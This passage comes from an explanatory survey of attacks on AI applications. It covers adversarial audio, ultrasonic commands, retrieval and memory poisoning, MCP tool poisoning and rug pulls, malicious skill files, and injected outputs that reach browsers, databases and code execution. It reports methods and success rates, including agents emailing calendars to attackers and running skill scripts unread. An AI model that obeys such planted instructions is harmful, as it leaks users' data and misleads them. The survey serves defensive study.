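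The attacker averages L over many different requests, so the change cannot depend on the wording of any one of them. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, and in failed attacks, attention tended to shift from the recording to the user's request. The last term counters this by penalising the recording until the attention it receives reaches a floor, κ. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for a single request succeeded 18% to 65% of the time on new requests, depending on the goal, while sounds computed for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

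Attackers face another difficulty with models that turn sound into tokens by matching it to the nearest entries in a list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry unchanged, so the attacker cannot calculate which way to adjust the sound. AudioHijack runs the model with the real entry but calculates the adjustment as though the model had used a weighted mixture of entries.

To disguise the change, AudioHijack alters the recording the way a room does. An echo adds weaker, delayed copies of a sound to itself:

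new sound at time t = sum over delays i of k(i) × old sound at time t − i

Here k(i) is the strength of the copy delayed by i. The attack starts from the echo of a real room and adjusts these strengths separately for each fifth of a second. The term E keeps the result close to the recording with the ordinary echo. The disturbance therefore sounds like reverberation instead of hiss.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Gemma-3n. They tried to make each model give ten replies, which included refusals, false claims and phishing links. For each model and reply, they altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. Average success rates for the five kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 84% to 94%. The 13,000 trials used only 130 altered recordings, so they are better evidence of how the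 attack performs across different requests than across different recordings. On SpeechGPT, the attack succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time, perhaps because that model has only 1,000 sound tokens, which leaves the attacker little room to adjust the recording.

Three of the models could use tools. An attack designed to make the model list the user's calendar and email it to the attacker succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

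They then sent altered recordings to three commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. The table shows how often each produced the intended behaviour.

| Intended behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it cannot hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
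| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are higher than an attacker should expect from a first attempt, because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded on a local model. The first two services run close relatives of the local models. Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with the local model but has a different, larger language model, which probably explains its lower rates. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between model families. They did not attack OpenAI's or Google's commercial voice services.

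The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is based on computed measures of sound quality, because the study included no listening tests. For speech, the difference between the altered recording and its reference had about 1/850 of the recording's power. A standard estimate of perceived speech quality gave the altered recording 3.16 on a scale that ends at about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for an older method that adds noise. But the reference already had an echo, so the scores show only that the attack changed little beyond that echo, not that a listener would fail to notice the echo itself.

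The attack succeeds less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, it succeeded 97% of the time when the altered 15 seconds were part of a one-minute recording, and 58% of the time when they were part of a ten-minute recording. Altering 30 seconds of the ten minutes raised the rate to 89%. Computing the 15-second change took 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics processors, depending on the length of the recording.

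### Loudspeakers, rooms and other models

AudioHijack's recordings reached the models as files. When a sound is played aloud, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort it. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played computed noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. They counted a trial as successful if Qwen2-Audio's output contained the attacker's phrase. Noise computed without regard to playback never worked, but noise worked in all ten trials when the calculation also simulated delays, background noise and missing frequencies. This result covers one model, which had no tools to call and whose weights were available to the attacker.

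Two studies of jailbreaks, where users try to get around a model's safety rules, also found that prepared sounds can still work when played aloud. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), attacks from 3 metres away succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) reports average success rates of 79% for a transcription pipeline and 75% for Gemini at 1.5 metres. Because these attackers were the users themselves, they did not have to hide the sound or guess the request.

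An attacker needs less precision to disrupt a speech recogniser than to make it transcribe a chosen command. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate after playback of 78% for altered speech and 7% for ordinary speech. Attacks that survive playback are usually audible. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) found that making such attacks less noticeable also made them more robust, but greatly increased the computation required.

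Attackers can also avoid notice by hiding spoken commands in ultrasound. The 2017 DolphinAttack did this against older voice assistants, whose microphones turned the inaudible signals back into speech. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few of the 20 volunteers, all from the researchers' own laboratory, noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker. The equipment included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker.

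Success also depended on the position of the attacker's speaker. At half a metre, the average success rate across all ten kinds of attack fell from 69% when the speaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Audible foreign speech worked from farther away, succeeding in 10 of 12 individual cases at 2 to 5 metres.

Outside the laboratory, AudioHijack is most plausible when an application built on an open model receives the attacker's file intact, as an upload or an attachment. An online meeting would add compression, noise suppression and other voices, and the study did not test their effects in a live call. Audible spoken instructions require no knowledge of the model, so they are easier to attempt in a meeting or video. None of these studies documents a victim outside an experiment, and their success rates do not measure how often real attackers try.

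### Defences for sound

Warning the model about injected instructions does little to stop them. In an AudioHijack test on Voxtral-Mini, adding examples of such instructions to the prompt lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. Asking the model to review its own reply caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies.

Altering the sound before it reaches the model can stop computed noise from working. Sadasivan and colleagues found that changing the sampling rate defeated the noise they had played aloud, as did EnCodec, a neural compression program, at every setting they tried. Noise reduction worked only at full strength. However, the researchers had not designed the noise to withstand any of these steps, and an attacker could account for them when computing it, as with delays and background noise.

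Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to detect AudioHijack by applying similar distortions and checking whether the model's output changed suspiciously, but this did little better than guessing. A simple classifier that examined the model's attention worked better. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker used a lower attention floor to avoid detection, the classifier caught 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. This defence needs access to the model's internal workings, which a developer who rents a model usually lacks.

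Liu and colleagues' defence looks for a second speaker. It separates the mixed sound into two tracks, compares the voices, and transcribes the weaker track. If the voices differ and the weaker track contains meaningful speech, it blocks the request. The defence cut the average success rate across the ten kinds of attack from 49% to about 14%. It raised no false alarms in 200 tests with station noise, but wrongly blocked 14% of requests in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. An attacker who replays or clones the user's voice might defeat it.

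Training can teach a model to ignore an inserted voice. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a model a recording that contains a spoken injection. They give an unchanged copy the same recording with the injection replaced by silence, and train the first copy to predict the same next tokens as the second. This method, ERASE, therefore teaches the model to keep using the rest of the recording. The table compares ERASE with a warning in the system prompt; with ARGUS, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs; and with SecOPD, another training method. The model tested is Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which answered 60.6% of questions correctly without an attack or a defence.

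| Defence | Followed the injection at least partly | Answered the user correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.2% | 28.6% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% | 58.5% |
| ERASE | 0.0% | 60.1% |

ARGUS reduced attack success nearly as much as ERASE, but the model answered incorrectly about two thirds of the time with it. On the larger 7B model, answers were correct slightly more often with SecOPD (64.2%) than with ERASE (63.4%). The injections were separate stretches of audible speech, and the attacker did not adapt to the defences. Hong and colleagues did not test speech that overlaps the user's or disturbances like AudioHijack's.

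A developer could also give the language model only a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. A disturbance computed for a model that takes audio directly would then affect the language model only if it changed the transcript, which AudioHijack was not designed to do. An instruction that the supplier speaks in the voice message would still reach the model.

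## What do stored memories, retrieved passages, tools and add-ons expose?

Text that an application stores or installs can affect many later conversations, including those of users the attacker has never contacted, whereas an instruction hidden in a picture or recording usually does its harm in the conversation where the model receives the file. The table lists the main kinds of stored and installed text.

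| Resource | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Anyone who can edit a source that the application collects | When a question resembles the passage | Until someone removes the passage |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the application saves | When the application recalls it, often in a later session | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies |
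| Tool description | The tool's publisher, or whoever takes over its server | Before the model calls any tool | As long as the tool stays connected |
| Tool result | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool returns | After the call | One session, unless the application saves it |
| Skill file (a package of instructions for an agent) | The skill's author | A summary at the start, the rest when the model chooses the skill | Until someone uninstalls it |

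Document stores, memories and skill files are untrusted data items. The functions that read them are direct entry points, as are the functions that receive tool descriptions and results.

### How a planted passage reaches the answer

Suppose the mail assistant can also search a store of contracts, product sheets and pages from suppliers' websites. The application splits these documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When the employee asks "Which supplier delivers fastest?", it computes a vector for the question Q and compares it with that of every passage T:

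score(Q, T) = similarity( f(Q), g(T) )

Here f and g are the neural networks that turn questions and passages into vectors. The few passages with the highest scores go into the context. A supplier that wants the model to name it as the answer can publish a false passage on its own website, but the passage has to score higher than nearly all the others and then lead the model to give that answer.

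Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced this attack and called its two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict, because a passage that only repeated the question would score very high for similarity but contain no answer. Earlier researchers had produced meaningless text that retrievers returned for many questions, but it could not make a model give a chosen answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. The first is written to make the model give the wrong answer when it is the model's only context. The second is added to make the passage more similar to the question without changing that answer.

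An attacker can get text into the store from which an application retrieves passages by editing Wikipedia, publishing a web page or, as an insider, adding a file to a company's own documents. In one test, the attacker chose the questions in advance and planted five passages for each in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, while five other attacks each succeeded on less than 70%. The attacker could not see the store or query the retriever or the model.

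The planted passages contain false statements but no commands. Like the altered PDFs that Liu and Ming tested, they can therefore mislead even a model that ignores instructions in its data.

Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both limit the attacker to one passage per question. In *ToxicRAG*, that passage presents the false answer as a recent factual change that several sources agree on.

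### Tests on realistic document stores

Early tests made the attacker's work easier than it would usually be. The documents were often so short that the application never had to split them, and users asked each question in exactly the words the attacker expected. Many applications also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages and passes on only the best. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that older attacks lose much of their effect when the application splits documents and reranks the results, while an attack designed for both steps does better.

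Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write passages that survive splitting. During training, they cut each passage at a random point and scored the two pieces separately:

reward = max( R(first piece), R(second piece) )

R is high when a piece is easy to retrieve, produces the attacker's answer and reads naturally. Because the reward comes from the better piece, the model learns to write passages in which at least one piece works on its own. Hu and colleagues also rewarded passages that worked for several wordings of the question.

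The main test of Confundo, an attack that plants text among the documents a model retrieves, used a system that split documents into passages of 128 tokens and gave the model the best three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, one planted text of about 31 words succeeded 88% of the time against the open model Llama 3 8B, compared with 54% for the best older attack. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by 7% and the older attacks' rates by a further 40% to 50%. Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time when the system used a reranker, and between 86% and 92% of the time when other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers. The attack can also slant the opinions a model gives. On controversial questions, it raised one model's share of negative answers from 6% to 60%.

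Attacks that plant text are harder when many documents compete to be recommended. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on Amazon product listings. They chose products that the reranker had placed last of ten, so the model that writes the recommendations would not normally receive them. An attack succeeded if the model included the product in its three recommendations after the listing was altered. The table gives averages over two retrievers. For the middle column, the researchers skipped retrieval and put the altered listing directly into the candidate list.

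| Attack | Retrieval skipped | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Model-written text, reasoning style | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Model-written text, review style | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Model-written text, tree search | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Computed tokens (three attacks) | At most 2.3% | At most 2.0% |

The fixed instruction made listings less similar to customers' searches, so about 40% of the altered listings dropped out at retrieval. The reasoning-style text repeats the customer's query, which moved the listing up the results. Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the danger. That is true of the fixed instruction, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded at least 40% of the time. The computed tokens had barely worked even without retrieval. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, chosen partly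 because it is easy to attack. A real shop would also use ratings and sales figures, which are harder to fake.

Three ready-made filters missed nearly all the text from the two most successful attacks. Yin and colleagues trained their own filter on examples of the same seven attacks, and it caught most of that text. But when one listing in ten was hostile, about three in ten of its alarms were false. They did not test it on attacks that weren't in its training data.

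A low attack success rate does not always mean that a defence has helped. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions on clean and poisoned stores, with and without each defence. Defences prevented some attacks but also made the model give the attacker's answer to questions where it had not done so without the defence. A single success rate combines the two effects. They also separate answers that endorse the false claim from those that only mention it, and the choice of measure can change which defence looks best.

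### An instruction that moves from one conversation to the next

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an application saves between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preferences about invoices. In the mail assistant, the attack would work as follows.

1. The employee asks for a summary of today's mail. One message states that the employee wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address.
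2. When the session ends, the application saves what seems worth keeping, including a note about where the invoices should go. The note may not record that the information came from a stranger.
3. Weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice. The application searches its memory for notes related to the request and puts this one in the context.
4. The assistant sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker.

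By the third step, the note looks like the employee's own preference. Because the note is stored in memory, the attacker can receive every invoice until somebody finds the note, whereas an attack without memory might have obtained only one.

Memory systems differ in what they save and return. To compare them, Yang and colleagues ran an agent through sequences of tasks, with each task in a new session, and added hostile text to one tool result in the first session. They counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later sessions. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first using simple wording for the hostile text and then using wording that another model had revised for each system. The table gives results for sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. Its columns for saved and retrieved text refer to the revised wording.

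| Memory system | What it stores | Text saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Served the attacker, simple wording | Served the attacker, revised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 100% | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 96% | 72% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 8% | 21% |
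| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 99% | 93% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti saved the hostile text every time but seldom retrieved it. In a run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which did not include the instruction. Mem0 stored the hostile text less often, perhaps because a model extracts facts from each session and can leave the instruction out. Both examples suggest that the design of the memory matters as much as the model's resistance to injection.

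The revised text often had no effect at first. With Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted in the first session in only 10% of runs, but in 40% of runs it did so at least once in a later session. Testing only the first session would have missed most of the attacks.

Hostile text can also spread to other memory entries. When an agent carries out the planted instruction, the application may save a record of that action, which can later look like an established practice. With A-MEM and the revised wording, of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text, 63% retrieved entries created or altered after the first session. Deleting only the original note would leave those entries in place.

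The attacks succeeded less often when Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 48 earlier, ordinary conversations and used tasks from several kinds of application. The agent with Letta never served the attacker, and agents with the other memory systems did so in 2% to 5% of later tasks. But the agent with Memora still served the attacker at least once in 45% of runs. A user with years of saved conversations may therefore be at less risk than a new user, although the attacker may need only one success.

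*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents which save and recall more do better on long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

Researchers have demonstrated several ways to write to memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes two earlier attacks, MINJA, which tricks an agent into carrying out and saving a malicious plan, and Zombie Agents, which plants instructions through web pages the agent reads. Some early studies assumed that the application saves everything. *MemPoison* (2026) instead uses text designed to survive when the application chooses what to save, and tests it on a real agent system. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about the user, which the models could use after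 the original content was gone. Warnings in the prompt worked as a defense for some models and attacks but not others.

There is less evidence that attackers use memory poisoning in practice. Yang and colleagues cite an October 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers. Microsoft's report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, covers what it calls "AI recommendation poisoning", which suggests commercial use. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and that most examples come from researchers.

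### Tools that the model only has to read about

Before a model can choose a tool, the application has to put each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs into the context, where the tool's results will also go. A tool's publisher can therefore influence the model through the description even if the model never calls the tool.

Many applications connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard developed by Anthropic. A publisher runs or distributes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to any application that supports the standard. Li and Gao (2025) count thousands of community-contributed servers in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. Users can find servers through directories called registries.

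Suppose the employee connects a currency converter to the mail assistant. The converter has no access to the mailbox. But if its description includes a false rule about how to send email, the model reads that rule alongside the description of the email tool and may follow it when sending a message. This attack is called tool poisoning. Limiting what the converter can do would not prevent the attack, because the model causes the harm through the email tool.

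A tool's results can have the same effect even if its publisher is honest. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack called ContextCrush on Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. When a developer asked for help, the agent fetched text from the documentation service Context7. The text contained hidden instructions to read the developer's files and copy them to a page the attacker controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub. The documentation tool supplied only text, while other tools read and sent the files. The account comes from a report by Noma Security, which also found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data.

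A tool can also change after the user has approved it. Some applications download the latest version of a server each time the agent starts, so the publisher, or someone who has hijacked the publisher's account, can replace a harmless version with a malicious one. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

Old server addresses create a similar risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, the security company Ox Security checked 5,095 server hostnames in public registries. More than 2% no longer led to a server, and some of those were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the missing server to any application that still tried to connect to it.

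Ox Security also showed that a broad permission can still apply after the user's reason for granting it has passed. A malicious server asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a file of secrets without Claude Code asking the user again. Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented. The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, an old model, but Claude Code didn't ask again because of how its permission system works.

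Fixing a tool to one exact version should prevent silent changes. The security company AIR, which sells scanners for plugins, claims in *Plugin4Shell* that attackers could bypass this protection in four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini) by swapping a trusted plugin for a malicious one, which the agent then installed automatically.

Some add-ons can control an assistant without adding text to its context. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found this problem in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Training the model to better resist prompt injection would not fix this, because the mistake is in ordinary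 code.

### Skill files and Skill-Inject

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a task such as making presentations. The application puts each skill's name and description in the system prompt. If the model selects a skill for the user's request, it opens the skill's main file and follows the instructions. Users can write their own skills but often install other people's from online marketplaces.

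Defences that separate instructions from data help little with skill files, because a skill file consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. The agent has to distinguish a harmful instruction from useful ones written by the same author. One example in *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be hard. A presentation skill includes an instruction to upload a backup of every edited file to a server. Whether that is theft depends on who owns the server and whether the user's company has approved it.

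Schmotz and colleagues added harmful instructions to 23 skills and combined them with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases. In 76 cases, the instruction was one that no agent should follow, such as deleting files or encrypting them and sending the password to the attacker. In the other 126, whether the agent should follow it depended on the context. The researchers ran these cases with no policy, with a policy that authorised the action and with one that prohibited it. They counted following the instruction as correct if the policy authorised it and as a security failure if the policy prohibited it.

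With no policy, agents followed the context-dependent instructions from 41% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% of the time (Gemini 3 Flash). The next table gives the results for the plainly harmful instructions. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if at least one of its five versions worked. Each version used a different skill, position in the file and user task.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five |
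|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different judge models, so the differences between them are approximate. The position of the instruction in the file affected success far more than the user's task did. The researchers did not tailor the wording to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. However, the companies have since replaced all of these models.

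Hiding the harmful code in a script increased the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the model reads before the user's request, raised the average success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7% when a policy prohibited the action. These figures come from the paper's tables. The averages in its text differ, but they also show that scripts and descriptions help the attacker.

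Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to check skills before installation. These judges approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the altered ones. However, most judges also rejected altered skills when a policy had authorised the added instruction, so a company that relied on such a judge would lose some skills it wanted to use.

Tracing harm back to a skill is also difficult. Noma Security's report notes that a log can show when an agent loaded a skill but not which sentence in it led the agent to delete a file, whereas a tool call leaves a record of what the agent sent and received. One advantage of skills over many MCP servers is that skills usually change only when the user updates them.

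### Malicious components in circulation

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) collected thousands of published skills and describes real malicious examples among them.

The largest count comes from an Ox Security study of 542,207 open-source components, which Infosecurity Magazine reported on in November 2026. The components were published as ordinary software packages, MCP servers or skills, and the study's percentages cover only those that Ox Security flagged as suspicious. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when a user installed or loaded them. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code when installed or loaded. A scanner that searches only for malicious code would miss many of these.

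The percentages do not show how common malicious components are. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many MCP servers or skills Ox Security flagged, so readers cannot calculate what share of all skills tells agents to send data out. Ox Security also sells security products, so it benefits if the threat looks large. In April 2026, it announced a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP that might affect 200,000 installations, which Anthropic dismissed as expected behaviour.

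Ox Security found that 82% of the flagged servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that most attackers publish hostile tools from the start rather than using rug pulls. But 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders cannot check what code is running, so the count could easily miss later changes.

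## How does text written by the model attack the software around it?

Text from a language model can do harm when other software acts on it. A browser may run it as a script, a database may execute it as a query, a command interpreter may run it as a command, and a package installer may download any package named in it. If an attacker has influenced the text, the model passes the attacker's input to a component that the attacker could not reach directly.

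Suppose the mail assistant now displays its replies in a web page, answers questions from the company's order database, and draws charts by writing code and running it on the company's server. The supplier has no access to the database or the server and can only send email. But the email enters the context of the model, which writes queries and code that the application runs. The functions that run them are indirect entry points for the supplier's text.

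JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) separates "isolated" prompt injection, where the damage stays in the generated text, from "integrated" prompt injection, where the model is connected to something that executes commands or makes decisions. An integrated injection usually exploits a type of weakness much older than language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub and found that three such weaknesses dominate: code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from stored data in a way that can run code).

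### A script in the user's browser

A web page mixes text with HTML and scripts, and the browser runs any script in the page with the page's rights. Cross-site scripting is an attack that gets a script into somebody else's page. In the mail assistant, the attack would work as follows.

1. The supplier's email contains an instruction, which enters the context.
2. The model's reply includes a piece of HTML with a script in it.
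3. The application inserts the reply into its web page unchanged.
4. The employee's browser runs the script as part of the assistant's page, so the script can use the employee's session.

The application lacks output encoding between steps 2 and 3. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that only display them. The browser would then show the employee the script as text instead of running it.

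*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an attack that Johann Rehberger demonstrated in DeepSeek's chat in 2024. A prompt made the model produce HTML containing a script, and the chat page rendered it immediately. The script could read the user's login token and cookies, which may be enough to take over the account. To attack someone else, an attacker would need the victim's chat to process the prompt, for example inside a document. Securing's *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* includes script injection through a document summary in its review of vulnerability reports on open-source applications.

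If the model's reply contains a script and the application saves the reply in a report, a support ticket or the chat history, the script can run again for everyone who opens that record. An image that the browser loads automatically can also leak data, without any script.

### A database query that exceeds the user's rights

For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job-posting website with a chatbot that uses the site's database to answer questions. They used LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software, which handles a question in three steps.

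1. LangChain puts the user's question and the names of the database's tables and columns into a prompt, and asks the model for an SQL query.
2. It extracts the query from the model's reply and runs it on the database.
3. It gives the results to the model and asks for an answer in ordinary language.

The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. When a user asked in plain English to change another person's phone number, the model wrote a SQL query that changed it. The attacker didn't need to know SQL. Nothing checked whether that user was allowed to make the change before the query ran.

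Pedro and colleagues then used the prompt to instruct the model never to change data and to return only the current user's records. These two rules stopped simple attempts, but longer or more deceptive requests got past both of them in all 30 trials with GPT-3.5.

An attacker could also leave the instructions in the database. Text planted in a job posting made the chatbot tell other users there were no jobs. This worked every time on the version that runs one query per question and 60% of the time on an agent that can run several. Another planted text made the agent change a victim's email address to the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the victim's original question normally.

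The attacks were tested on seven models, five of which were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the attack on the email address could not be reproduced on it. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, that attack changed the address but either left traces in the answer or sent the agent into an endless loop.

These models are long out of date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, but they did not work on improving the prompts. Their failure is only weak evidence that the newer models are safe, because the image attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also looked nearly harmless until the attacker searched for better wording.

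This kind of attack can work even when the model only supplies a value to a fixed query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a 2025 report about a shop's chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a fixed lookup function. The function did not check who had placed the order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers were predictable, so the attacker could request one after another. In older web applications, the same mistake let people see other customers' orders by changing a number in the page's address.

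### Code that runs on the server

*Generative AI Models* (2024) gives an example of the third case. A website accepts mathematical problems in ordinary language, has a model write code to solve them, runs the code on its server and returns the result. An attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

JFrog found a flaw of this kind in Vanna.AI, a Python library for asking questions of a database. By default, the library also presented the results as a chart. The vulnerable code path makes two separate requests to the model.

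1. The user's question goes to the model, which writes an SQL query.
2. Vanna.AI runs the query.
3. It builds a second prompt from the question, the query and a description of the results, and asks the model for Python code that draws a chart.
4. It runs that code on the server with Python's `exec` function, which executes any text as a program.

An instruction in the question can therefore affect the chart code, either directly or through the query. The first reply had to be a valid query, or the process stopped with an error at step 2. JFrog found a question that produced a valid query and also led the model to add the attacker's code to the chart program.

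Step 4 lacked isolation. The generated program needed only the query results and a chart library, but it ran inside the application with the same access as the application itself. GCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), a public record of the vulnerability, classes it as code injection and rates the possible technical impact as total. It lists the exploitation status as proof of concept, which is not evidence that criminals used the flaw. After JFrog's report, Vanna.AI's maintainer published a guide on running the library more safely.

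Tong Liu, who found the same flaw independently, had also worked on LLMSmith, a tool that searches for such flaws systematically and is described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023). LLMSmith examines a framework's source code for chains of function calls that lead from a user's input, through the model, to a function that executes code. The researchers then write prompts to test whether an attacker can exploit the chain. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), an early version of the study found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. It also tested 51 applications, of which 16 allowed code execution and one allowed SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report a final total of 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, with 11 of the vulnerabilities receiving entries in the public CVE catalogue of known flaws.

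Command injection can reach software that runs only on the victim's computer. Snyk Labs, a security research group, found an MCP server for managing Amazon's cloud services that built operating-system commands from text supplied by the model, without checking it for extra commands. An outsider usually can't connect to such a server, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that an attacker could plant an instruction in a file of a shared code repository. When a developer gives that file to a coding assistant and asks for a list of stored data, the model may add the attacker's command to its tool call. The command then runs with the server's permissions, which may include the developer's access to the cloud account.

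Even the code that interprets a tool call can be vulnerable. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects 116 flaws in software around language models, cites one in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models. The flaw allowed an attacker to run code.

### Eight old attacks and one new test

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's August 2026 paper groups these cases as "LLM-mediated web attacks". It covers eight kinds of attack, five from earlier research or public reports and three that the researchers constructed by analogy.

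| Attack | Component that trusts its input | Basis | Older defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Browser | Documented | Encode or clean the reply before displaying it |
| SQL injection | Database | Documented | Restrict the account and the permitted queries |
| Template injection | Program that fills in page templates | Documented | Insert the reply as data, never as a template |
| Command injection | Operating system's command interpreter | Documented | Check the arguments before running a command |
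| Access to other people's records | Lookup function | Documented | Check that the user may see the record |
| Cross-site request forgery | Store that holds an assistant's memory | Constructed | Require proof that the user's own page sent the request |
| XML external entities | Program that reads XML files | Constructed | Turn off references to outside files |
| Server-side request forgery | Function that fetches web addresses | Constructed and tested | Allow only approved addresses |

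In the table's version of cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes the user's browser send a request to the AI assistant's memory. The browser attaches the user's login details, so the assistant stores a false fact as though the user had approved it. The attack requires no prompt injection at the start because the model only reads the false fact later.

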